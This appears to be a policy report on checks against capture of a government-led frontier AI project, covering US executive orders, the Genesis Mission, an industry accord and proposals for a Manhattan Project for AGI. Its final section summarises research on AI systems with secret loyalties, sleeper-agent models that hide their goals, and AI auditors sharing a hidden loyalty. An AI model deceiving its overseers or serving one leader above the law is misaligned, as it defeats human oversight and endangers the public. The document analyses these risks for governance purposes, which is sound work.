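# Oversight and Checks for Government-Led Frontier AI Projects

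## What a government-led AI project is and who could check it

A government-led AI project is an effort to develop the most capable AI systems in which a government sets the goals and funding and makes the main decisions, regardless of who employs the engineers. The United States had no such project in early December 2026, but there were proposals for one. In 2024, a congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program", a reference to the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. People who write about the idea fall roughly into three camps. Some would build the project quickly under the president's direction, some oppose concentrating the technology in a single project, and some would build it only with checks that Congress writes into law. All three camps face the problem of how to stop a president, or a handful of officials, from using the project for their own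 ends.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a model at the frontier one year is usually ordinary the next. The 2024 commission defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive domains. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in their non-statutory documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The new term is the president's preferred name for advanced AI, not an accepted technical category, as Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* pointed out. The administration still has to propose a federal definition, so it is not yet clear from the term alone which systems a policy covers.

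Capture occurs when an executive or small group uses a public project for its own power, outside the purposes and limits set by law. For example, if Congress paid for a system that finds weaknesses in foreign computer networks, an official who used it on an opposition party's email would be engaging in capture. A president's lawful use of the same system in a foreign operation would not be capture, even if most voters disliked the operation. AI may make capture easier than earlier technologies did, because a system could have singular loyalty (it obeys one leader above the law and the institution it serves) and because a few people could have exclusive access to it, shutting out everyone else, including overseers.

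### Four degrees of government control

When government involvement is light, a company builds a model and lets officials test it before release. The company keeps the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with enough computing power can run) and decides when to release the model. Officials learn what the model can do and gain some time to repair their own computer systems. In the weeks before release, they also have a tool that most of the public lacks, so early access involves a little exclusive access.

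Contracts give the government more control, because an agency that pays for a model or for research can write conditions into the agreement and stop paying if the company breaks them. The amount of control depends on how badly the company needs the money, and a firm with plenty of private customers can do without the contract. The contractor also often keeps ownership of what it develops. In the Energy Department's AI research program, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, research teams typically keep their inventions while the government gets rights to use them.

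Equity with voting rights gives the government a say in how a company is run, because voting shareholders help choose the board, which hires and dismisses the chief executive. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, has proposed an AI sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments that would hold voting shares in AI companies. The risk of capture depends on both the size of the holding and who casts the votes. If the president can dismiss the fund's managers at will, he in practice controls the votes. If the managers have fixed terms and must publish how they voted, Congress and the public can at least see what the government wants from the company. A minority shareholder cannot dictate to a board, but a company that also needs federal contracts and permits might treat the government's wishes as instructions even if its stake is small.

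The form with the most government control is a centralized project, which replaces competing developers with one. The government, or a single contractor under its direction, has the model weights, computers and researchers, and decides what the system is for and who may use it. A program modeled on the Manhattan Project could take this form, or it could run alongside private firms without absorbing them. The two versions pose rather different risks.

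As government control over an AI project increases, fewer outside parties can refuse to cooperate. A company that grants early access can withdraw it, and a contractor can decline the next contract. A centralized project has no outside developer who could refuse, so any refusal must come from within the state. But a federal project would use public money and employees, so public law would apply to it. It would be subject to spending rules and oversight by internal investigators, which have no equivalent inside a private laboratory. More government control therefore increases the need for legal checks and also makes more of the project subject to them, though they might not work.

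### What each check can see and what it can stop

Congress learns what agencies are doing from their reports, from testimony to its committees and from what officials hand over under subpoena. Its main means of control is the appropriation, a law that permits agencies to spend money for a stated purpose. It can also pass a bill forbidding an activity, but the president may veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Members can use these powers only against activities they know about. Very few of them may know enough to object to a special access program, a classified program that is open only to named people and has its own rules for reporting to Congress.

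An inspector general is an official inside an agency who audits and investigates it and reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors general have the closest view of any overseer because they can demand the agency's records and question its staff. They can recommend changes, refer suspected crimes to the Department of Justice and warn Congress, but they cannot order a program to stop. Each has authority only over their own agency, and the White House has no inspector general.

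A court can rule only on disputes that someone brings to it. Whoever sues must have standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own, which is hard to show if they do not know that officials used a secret system against them. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, its right to withhold evidence from a court when disclosure would endanger national security. If a case gets past these obstacles, the judge has more direct power than an inspector general, because a judge can issue an injunction ordering officials to stop, and officials who continue anyway break the law.

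A divided chain of decision is an internal check that applies before the project acts. Congress could require, for example, that two officials from different agencies both approve before anyone trains a new model or connects it to a military network. Both would see the request in advance, which a judge or an auditor rarely does, and either could block it by refusing to sign. The president's power to dismiss executive branch officials, known as the removal power, could undermine this check. If the president can replace a reluctant official the same day, the second signature is no longer an independent check.

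### Where the United States stands in December 2026

Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the frontier models. Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates how they develop or use AI, as KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* noted in October, although California and some other states have enacted narrower rules. Federal involvement consists mostly of measures the president set up himself: a science program, an order on early access, an accord with six companies and a task force. These are all relatively light forms of involvement, and none gives the government command of a frontier developer.

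### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy runs it and aims to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Researchers in fields such as fusion or materials could reach that goal without anyone building AGI. Still, the mission is the easiest of the four to mistake for a national AGI project, because in the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

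*Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order published in the Federal Register, puts the energy secretary in charge of the American Science and Security Platform, the mission's computing infrastructure, and lets the secretary choose a senior political appointee to run daily operations. It gives general leadership of the mission to the president's science adviser. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, directs the mission. The president can dismiss all of these officials, so although they share the work, the chain of decision is not divided in the sense above.

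Genesis controls a platform that draws on federal scientific data, and the research awards made under its name. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 8 October, announced 18 more awards, which brought the first-year total to 297 projects. Gil said in MeriTalk that his office had received more than 5,000 proposals. The mission does not control any company's frontier models, but it partly depends on them. Industry partners have pledged $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

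The mission began without an act of Congress, and its funding shows both the strength and the limits of appropriations as a check. The White House requested $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers rejected the request. In November, Senate appropriators released a draft that would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three of the department's offices. The department is meanwhile running on a stopgap law that holds spending at the previous year's level and expires on 11 December. Gil told FedScoop that the mission could not reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own".

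Congress's refusal mattered, but it did not halt the work, because around 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, presumably from money Congress had already granted for other purposes. The source of such money is already disputed. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, records that Gil has rejected reports that his office diverts research funds to Genesis. A legislature that wants to limit a program through its budget has to be able to trace what the program spends, including money drawn from other accounts. This would be much harder for a classified program than for Genesis, which has public awards and a director who gives interviews.

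### Early access under the June 2026 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had postponed it two weeks earlier over concerns that it might stifle innovation, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The order sets up voluntary early access for the government. A developer may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, some of whom the two choose together. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also rules out reading the early-access section as authority for mandatory licences or permits.

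The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides which models count as covered, using a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities. A model that was exceptional at, say, persuasion or military planning but mediocre at hacking could therefore fall outside the arrangement. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, among others, but none of them can block the decision.

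Agencies may share the benchmark results with AI developers and researchers as appropriate. The order does not require anyone to report them to Congress or an inspector general, though either could still ask for them under its ordinary powers. As is standard in executive orders, it also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a plaintiff would need some other legal ground.

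Trump cited the general authority of the Constitution and the laws for the access scheme and named no AI statute. He or a successor can revoke or rewrite it without Congress. The accord and the task force that followed in the autumn have not created a legal duty either, since the companies signed the accord voluntarily and the task force has so far been asked only for recommendations.

### The White House Accord of 29 September

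Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on how companies supervise themselves through internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The firms agreed to work with independent auditors who assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, and to try to keep their systems from hacking into others (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though Trump has called it morally binding. The vice president presented the administration's approach as working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

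The commitments had few dates attached for two months, until administration officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to do three things by 31 December 2026: form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how they would put their internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review compliance.

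These dates let people check whether a company has kept its word, which is an improvement on September, but a company that misses one breaks no law. The accord also doesn't address the problem of capture, since it covers what companies' systems might do but not what officials might do with them. An auditor hired by OpenAI to watch its models has no obvious role inside the Pentagon. If the government took over a developer, the company's board committee might well disappear along with the board.

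### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October. The group will coordinate federal AI policy. It will not do AI research or operate as a technology company, according to Financial Express. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the role the government should play, which gives it until 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. It will also examine how the government receives reports of AI-related hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements that fit within existing legal authority.

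Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force. The other members include Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

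The Force has no statute of its own, and membership gives nobody new legal powers. Its members already have considerable powers in their regular jobs, over intelligence, consumer protection, military research and federal hiring, and a government starting a frontier project would need most of those offices. The Force reports to the White House, where no inspector general has jurisdiction, although the members' own agencies can still be reviewed by their inspectors general. None of this is unusual for a presidential task force that writes a report, but it would be a poor model for overseeing a frontier project.

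Besides the December meeting, the main development since October came on 5 November, when the Department of Justice announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which will be its principal contact with Clayton's group. The law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the underlying memorandum. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it as they seek to open an investigation that involves AI, and again before they bring charges. The stated purposes are to keep cases from interfering with one another and to pursue foreign actors, criminal organizations and fraudsters. But inspectors general also send suspected crimes to the department. If an official misused a federal AI system, the department's task force, which is in regular contact with the president's, could learn of the case before any court did.

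### The missing statute

The closest thing to a general federal statute is a draft of nearly 270 pages called the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated in June. It would give a legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI systems, and authorize $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029. The executive branch set up the office without formal authorization from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

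The draft would also require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the government, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would evaluate how well security protocols protect model weights. Both provisions would give people outside the White House a legal right to information that they now get only if someone chooses to share it. The draft would stop states from passing their own laws on how companies develop frontier models. Its sponsors gave no date for introducing it as a bill when they published it.

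## The case for a national program run by the executive branch

The best-known proposal for a national AGI project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which lawmakers created in October 2000 to report to Congress each year on how economic ties with China affect national security. The commission can recommend laws, but Congress doesn't have to pass them. Its members in 2024 included Michael Kuiken, who had worked in Congress for two decades, partly as Senator Chuck Schumer's senior national security adviser, according to ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. Other members included Randall Schriver, a former Pentagon official, and Jacob Helberg, who advised the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir.

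### What the commission asked Congress for

The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published on 19 November with the approval of all 12 commissioners, made 32 recommendations. Its first recommendation was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. The report defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people across all cognitive domains and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These targets differ, since a system could match most people at everything and still be worse than the best mathematicians at mathematics. A program with an unclear goal is hard for Congress to close, because its managers can always argue that they haven't reached it.

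The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", along with money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Many federal programs depend on annual appropriations, so a company that needs four years to build a data center can't be sure the government will still be paying in the third year. A multiyear contract reduces that risk, and it also makes it more expensive for Congress to withdraw, since the government usually owes compensation if it cancels early. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission stressed partnerships with private firms but offered no specific investment strategy. The authority could therefore cover anything from buying access to an existing model to paying for a new one.

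The commission also wanted the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. The system requires suppliers that can't deliver everything on time to fill the government's rated orders before ordinary ones, and DX is the higher of its two ratings. If a chipmaker had promised the same processors to a private AI lab and to the national project, the project would get them. This would give officials some leverage over companies that declined to take part, because those companies would have to wait for chips.

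The recommendation contains no duty to report to Congress, no inspector general and no rule about who may use the finished system. In another recommendation on the same list, the commissioners proposed that the Commerce Department give congressional committees all relevant information within 30 days of licensing an export to a company on its restricted list. They therefore asked for closer scrutiny of a single export license than of the AGI program. The AGI recommendation was only a short proposal, though, and Congress could have added checks when it wrote the law.

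### Designs that answer to the president

In an interview with Axios (2025) the following February, Kuiken said he expected the project to work through contracts with AI companies, as he said the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project had. On the details, he said "We sort of left that to the executive branch". When the interviewer raised the danger of people losing control of AGI, Kuiken answered that he would "rather have the United States government with this capability" and would take American democracy over the Chinese government. He accepted that the country would have to confront risks along the way. Schriver said in the same interview that complacency would worry him more than a lack of regulation.

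Most Americans would probably share Kuiken's preference, but his answer only settles which country should hold AGI, not which Americans would control it. The commission left the design to the executive, and so left that second choice to the people whom any checks would have to restrain.

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on technology and national security, laid out more of the design in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president. The memo recommends running several "moonshot" programs at the same time. One would be a computing cluster on a military base in the Washington region, where officials would have ready access to it and military engineers could build quickly. The president's AI adviser would oversee this system and a general would run it. A six-month steering committee, modeled on the committee of scientists that started American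 work on radar and the atomic bomb in 1940, would report directly to the president.

Several projects would protect the country against one team's technical mistakes but would do much less to prevent capture, because all of them would answer to the same president. If the managers of one project refused an improper order, the president could take it to another. The memo gives no role to Congress, inspectors general or the courts. It also proposes an infrastructure bank that would attract private capital and reduce the need for federal funds, which would weaken appropriations as a check. The think tank wants the National Security Council to prepare options for the president to destroy or disrupt hostile AGI systems, so the president would gain offensive tools as well as a research program.

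This structure's main attraction is speed. A president can settle a dispute between the Pentagon and the Energy Department in an afternoon, while a committee might take months. The memo's model for the Washington system is Operation Warp Speed, the federal effort to produce Covid vaccines, which began in 2020 and had vaccines in use by the end of that year. But Warp Speed's leaders needed the Food and Drug Administration to authorize their vaccines, and outside scientists could study the results once the public received them. The think tank copied Warp Speed's chain of command but included nothing comparable to the FDA.

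### The danger of coming second

The argument behind both proposals starts from competition with China. If a hostile state reached AGI first, it might gain a military and economic lead that nobody could reverse, so the United States must not come second. Companies can't keep foreign spies out or get enough chips, power and land by themselves, so the government has to lead. Someone will then control an extremely powerful system, and an elected president is a better choice than a company's chief executive. A reader can accept the first step and reject the others.

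The USCC's public evidence on China is in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of its 2024 report. The chapter describes a large industrial policy. China adopted a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and one estimate put state-led investment in semiconductors at more than $150 billion since 2014. But the money supported a whole industry, with about 50 companies developing AI models by June 2024. Robin Li, who runs the Chinese technology company Baidu, complained that July that there were too many models and that they wasted computing power. A Manhattan Project would be unlikely to spread its resources this way. The chapter does describe one model under central control, but that system is based on Xi Jinping's political philosophy and takes its answers from a fixed pool of official sources, which seems an unlikely route to AGI.

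The same chapter puts the United States ahead in chips, computing power and models. It cites an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, thought Chinese companies were at least two years behind their American peers in AI. Helberg nevertheless told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Critics who searched the nearly 800-page report found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. They also found basic errors, such as references to a "ChatGPT-3", which has never existed. These errors suggest that few AI specialists checked the text, though they don't refute the recommendation.

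Two replies to the critics are reasonable. First, the commissioners received classified briefings, so they may have known things they couldn't publish. Second, Kuiken's defense didn't depend on proof of a Chinese race. He told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time and that the intelligence agencies might not warn them. The Chinese company DeepSeek then surprised much of the world in January 2025 with R1, a model close to the American frontier. But an unexpectedly good model from a company isn't evidence of a secret state program. Kuiken's reasoning would also justify a crash program in any year, whatever the evidence, even though better intelligence and a plan held in reserve would cost far less.

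The think tank's memo offers more direct evidence of Chinese intentions. It names the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence as national programs that openly aim to achieve AGI. But it doesn't give a budget or computing power for either, and it describes their work as basic research, talent development and cognitive science. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the commission, points out that the Chinese term often translated as "artificial general intelligence" refers to broadly capable AI, without equating it to human intelligence. An institute with the phrase in its name could therefore be working towards something more modest than what the commission means by AGI.

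By 2026, witnesses who disagreed on much else described China as a follower. Chan (2026), a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI and wanted to put AI to practical use. Mahmood (2026), a more hawkish witness from the America First Policy Institute, told the same committee that China hoped to overtake the United States by 2030 but that "its ambitions outstrip its abilities". By Luong's figures for 2025, xAI's Grok 4 took about 33 times as much computation to train as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The commission's 2026 report still found a significant gap in computing power, mainly because of American export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*.

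China is nonetheless a close competitor. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a widely used index of model performance at about a quarter of the price. In November, a staff bulletin listed on the USCC's *Research* page highlighted proposed Chinese rules to restrict exports of frontier AI models. Such rules would make sense if Beijing regarded its best models as strategic assets. Luong also leaves open whether China prefers its strategy of wide adoption or has settled for it because it lacks chips. If it has settled, it might start racing once it has more chips. The public evidence so far shows China competing strongly with less computing power, but no crash program to build AGI.

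The danger of coming second also depends on how long a lead would last. The United States had the atomic bomb for four years before the Soviet Union tested one. If China could match an American AGI within a year or two, the head start would matter mainly if the United States did something drastic with it, such as disabling China's data centers. The president and a few advisers would probably make that decision, so supporters who expect more from a short lead are also proposing to give those few people more power.

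### Whether the work needs a state

Even if the race is real, the government needs to build AGI itself only if companies can't build it safely. Companies don't seem to need the government's money. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to an estimate that Luong cites. The estimate for China's major cloud providers was less than $40 billion, though another forecast put Chinese spending as high as $98 billion. These sums also make the think tank's plan look optimistic. The think tank assumed that the government could afford several AGI programs at once because AGI, unlike the space race, isn't purely a matter of hardware.

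The government has land, control over federal permits and the power to put its own orders first through a DX rating. These could help any developer, not just a government one, since officials can speed up permits for a private data center too. A DX rating wouldn't produce any more chips in the short run. It would take them from other American buyers, including the private labs that currently give the country its lead. If the government project took a few years to match those labs, diverting their chips could slow the United States down.

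The security argument is stronger. A foreign intelligence service can bribe an engineer or threaten a relative abroad, and a company has few ways to find out. The government has security clearances, counterintelligence officers and guarded sites. These aren't foolproof, as the Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project showed, but they're more than most companies can manage alone. The government could also require companies to meet higher standards without taking over their work. The think tank's own memo recommends mandatory cybersecurity standards and rules for protecting model weights.

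Even when the weights are secure, a rival can steal a model's capabilities by sending it huge numbers of questions through its public service and training a new model on the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A company that depends on selling access can make extraction harder, but it can't close its service to customers and stay in business. A government project could keep its model off the market, which may be the best argument for having the state build the most capable systems itself. But very few people can examine a model that nobody outside the project can use. Without a law that guarantees access for overseers, keeping the model secret from Chinese labs would also give the president's staff exclusive access to it.

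### Presidents and company heads

Supporters can object to leaving AGI to private firms on the grounds that a president is already more accountable than the head of an AI company. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and public law governs what agencies do. A company's chief executive answers to a board and shareholders, and at some companies, including Meta, the founder controls most of the votes.

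But elections come every four years, and a president in a second term can't run again. Voters also can't judge a program they know nothing about. Between elections, much of a president's accountability comes from committees that demand records, courts that hear challenges and journalists who find people willing to talk. The think tank wanted its programs to be "accountable to the President", which establishes who gives the orders, but somebody outside the White House still has to be able to find out what those orders were. A project that reports only to the president loses much of the accountability that made a president seem the safer choice.

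A company's chief executive who tried to seize power with an AI system would face a government with police, prosecutors and an army, most of which a president would already command. So a president can be more accountable than a chief executive in ordinary times and still be able to do more damage with the same system.

Supporters of executive control might reply that a race leaves no time for outside approval. For some decisions this is a serious objection. Requiring three agencies to agree before every training run could delay work by weeks, and a rival might use that time. Reporting causes much less delay. The commission thought the Commerce Department could tell Congress about an export license within 30 days, and an AGI program could report major decisions on a similar schedule without pausing its work. Urgency is a reason to limit the number of approvals needed in advance, but it doesn't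 explain why the commission asked for no reports from the program.

### What became of the recommendation

Congress has not created the program. In February 2025 the commissioners were still circulating their report among lawmakers and officials, but Axios reported that Congress was largely occupied with a budget bill. In November 2025 the executive branch compared its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but did not make AGI the goal. The Super Intelligence Force could revive the original idea when it reports on what role the government should play in AI.

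The commission's priorities also changed. The USCC's *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* (2025) opens with a proposal to put export controls, sanctions and similar economic tools under one authority. In that year's report, the commission also urged Congress to launch a major quantum technology initiative, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). By April 2026 Schriver was chair and Kuiken vice chair, according to the USCC's *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), the transcript of a commission hearing on Chinese data policy. That August, Kuiken called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), which describes a Reuters interview. The commission made 30 recommendations in its 2026 report that November. The summary in 聯合新聞網's *美國會報告：中國結合多重手段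 加大對台施壓* mentions data protection, chip production and Taiwan's resilience, but no AGI program.

In the House, attention has moved towards theft and cheap Chinese models. The April 2026 hearing at which Chan and Mahmood testified was titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". In November the House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were already in wide use across the American economy. It found that the United States had no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted, and its first group of recommendations is about building one. Building one would be nearly the reverse of the 2024 proposal, since a government can't keep an open-weight model to itself.

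## The case against placing frontier AI under one government project

Every earlier state program, however secret, needed many people. A president who wanted to misuse the atomic bomb would have needed officers to pass on the order and a crew to fly the aircraft, and any of them could have refused. Critics of a national AI project worry that a president with sufficiently advanced AI could do without most of these people, so they expect such a project to be easier to capture than any earlier government program.

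Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a detailed version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, an AI strategy research organization. They identify three risk factors for a coup, in which a small group illegally takes control of a state: singular loyalty, secret loyalties and exclusive access. A coup is the most extreme kind of capture, but the same conditions would help an official who wanted to turn a federal AI system on a single political opponent, because he too would need a system that obeys him and whose actions nobody else can see.

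### Staff who can refuse orders

Soldiers and civil servants restrain a president because they have their own reasons to refuse. O'Keefe (2026) points out in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that their values usually differ from the president's to some degree, and that they have an independent duty to uphold the Constitution. They also lack many of the president's legal protections, so an officer who follows an illegal order may go to prison even if the president who gave it never does. An AI system trained simply to obey wouldn't fear prosecution or worry about its next job.

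A corrupt tax official can harass only a limited number of people, but O'Keefe expects that a single AI system could eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy. Its design would then matter at least as much as the choice of department head, so he wants to require congressional approval before the riskiest deployments.

Forethought doesn't claim government AI will be loyal to one person by default. Many people will press for systems that follow the law, especially in the military. But a president has authority over the armed forces, so a demand that military AI obey the commander in chief would sound reasonable. Developers would still have to decide what the system does when an order seems to break the law, or when the president and a court disagree about what the law is. In a war they would have less time to decide, and critics would find it harder to object.

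American law might not prohibit a robot army that simply obeys the president. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson said that such an army would go against the intention of the Constitution, but he wasn't confident that the text rules it out. If it doesn't, a president could acquire one without breaking any law, and nobody would be left to refuse a later illegal order. Congress could close this gap with a statute, but it would have to act before the military deployed the systems.

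Human staff do not always restrain leaders who try to gain power. Davidson's examples include Venezuela, a healthy democracy for decades until its leaders removed the checks on their power, and Hungary, where something similar has happened more recently. Both governments had human staff throughout. People seem to be better at refusing a sudden and plainly illegal order than at stopping a slow accumulation of power. Replacing them with AI therefore matters most in the armed forces, where soldiers would receive the order to use violence against fellow citizens.

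An AI system trained to refuse illegal orders could be a better safeguard than a person in one respect, because a person can be bribed or have their family threatened. But if the project reported only to the president, the president's appointees would choose how the system was trained.

### Secret loyalties and exclusive access

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are the most likely people to create one. Unlike a president, they can't openly insist that military systems follow their orders. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, the director of a centralized American project turns on the president. So even a president who cares only about his own position has a reason to let outsiders audit the project's models.

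Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Forethought regards the deception in current models as basic and easy to discover, and thinks that planting a loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult today. This could change once AI systems do most of the work of building new ones, because fewer people would be watching and one disloyal generation could shape the next. Detection methods will also improve, but auditors might have to use much weaker AI than the project has.

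Exclusive access to frontier AI could arise for ordinary reasons. As systems become more dangerous, a project has good reason to limit which employees can use them. A head of state or project leader can claim an exemption, citing national security or their own productivity. Automation would also leave fewer researchers who need the systems for their work. The few people with access could then get political and technical advice that their opponents couldn't match.

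Forethought also expected fewer organizations to stay at the frontier as training costs rose. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the difficult benchmark GPQA Diamond. The field hasn't narrowed so far, as Moonshot AI's progress shows.

All three risk factors depend on AI far more capable than anything that existed when Forethought published, and singular and secret loyalties also require the government or military to use such systems. Davidson told AXRP that recent studies of AI persuasion had surprised him, but he thought the training methods of 2025 did little to teach models strategic planning. The Pentagon is keen to use the AI it can get, and on 9 January 2026 the defense secretary ordered the military to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Singh 2026, *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*). An AI-first force could still have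 people at every point where someone might need to refuse, so the order is only weak evidence that the human check is disappearing.

### One project compared with several

Forethought published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which it calls a rough research note, four months before its report on coups. Its best guess is that centralizing AGI development would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, though Forethought is very uncertain. Most of the note covers effects that could count for or against centralizing.

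A single project looks best on security. It would have fewer systems to defend, a bigger security budget than any one company and probably the government's own protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and spies might start trying earlier, before the defenses were ready. Forethought therefore expects centralizing to help more against terrorists and other weaker thieves than against China, which has the skills to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive to do so. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones combined. The government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies, although Forethought says it isn't an expert on whether this would work.

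A single project's effect on racing depends on which developers are competing. Merging the American developers would remove most of the pressure to release a model before a competitor does, though teams inside the project might still compete. It would also remove some useful competition. Companies currently examine each other's models, and some publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their rivals. Regulation might reduce the harmful competition and keep the useful kind, but it is hard to write good rules for risks that people barely understand.

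Forethought's reasoning is less obvious when applied to competition with China. Pooling American chips could speed up the project and lengthen its lead, and a long lead would let the country slow down when its systems become dangerous. But China might respond by centralizing too, or by trying to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and a lack of new ideas might also slow the American project. Even with a comfortable lead, a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause. This point seems especially persuasive because the 2024 commission gave that justification.

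Some critics think the fear of losing the AI race to China is exaggerated. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people who expect China to win if America paces its development misjudge China's capabilities. The title refers to the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles.

A single government project that extended the US lead over China would also extend its own lead over everyone else in the United States. Companies that compete for customers have to sell something close to their best models. A single project wouldn't have to, so opposition parties, journalists and members of Congress might have much weaker AI than the president's staff. Supporters of the project tend to treat the lead as a benefit, but they usually consider only the lead over China.

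The size of this domestic gap depends partly on what foreign companies release. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* put the American lead over China at two to three months in 2026. If Chinese companies kept publishing open-weight models that close to the American frontier, Americans outside the project wouldn't be very far behind. But this would be an unreliable safeguard, because Beijing could stop the releases at any time, and the export rules it has proposed for frontier models suggest it might. Forethought also warns that once AI speeds up AI research, a delay of a few months could mean an enormous difference in capability.

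### How many people must agree

When several developers build frontier AI, misusing it requires more people to cooperate or at least keep quiet. In AXRP, Davidson compares AI developers to weapons manufacturers. No single arms company could take over the United States today, because the country buys from several suppliers and needs soldiers to operate the weapons. If one AI project designed all the military's autonomous systems, a hidden flaw or loyalty in its models could affect all of those systems.

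Several projects could also check one another. Outside experts testing a model for secret loyalties need tools about as good as its developer's, and a rival developer would have them. If one project were far ahead, only that project could supply good tools, and its own AI systems might carry out the audit. Those systems could share the secret loyalty that the auditors were looking for.

An independent company can also refuse the government openly. According to O'Keefe, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute involving rules for the military use of AI, and a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction on 26 March 2026. Federal employees inside a centralized project would have no comparable way to refuse, because the government would keep the model even if they resigned.

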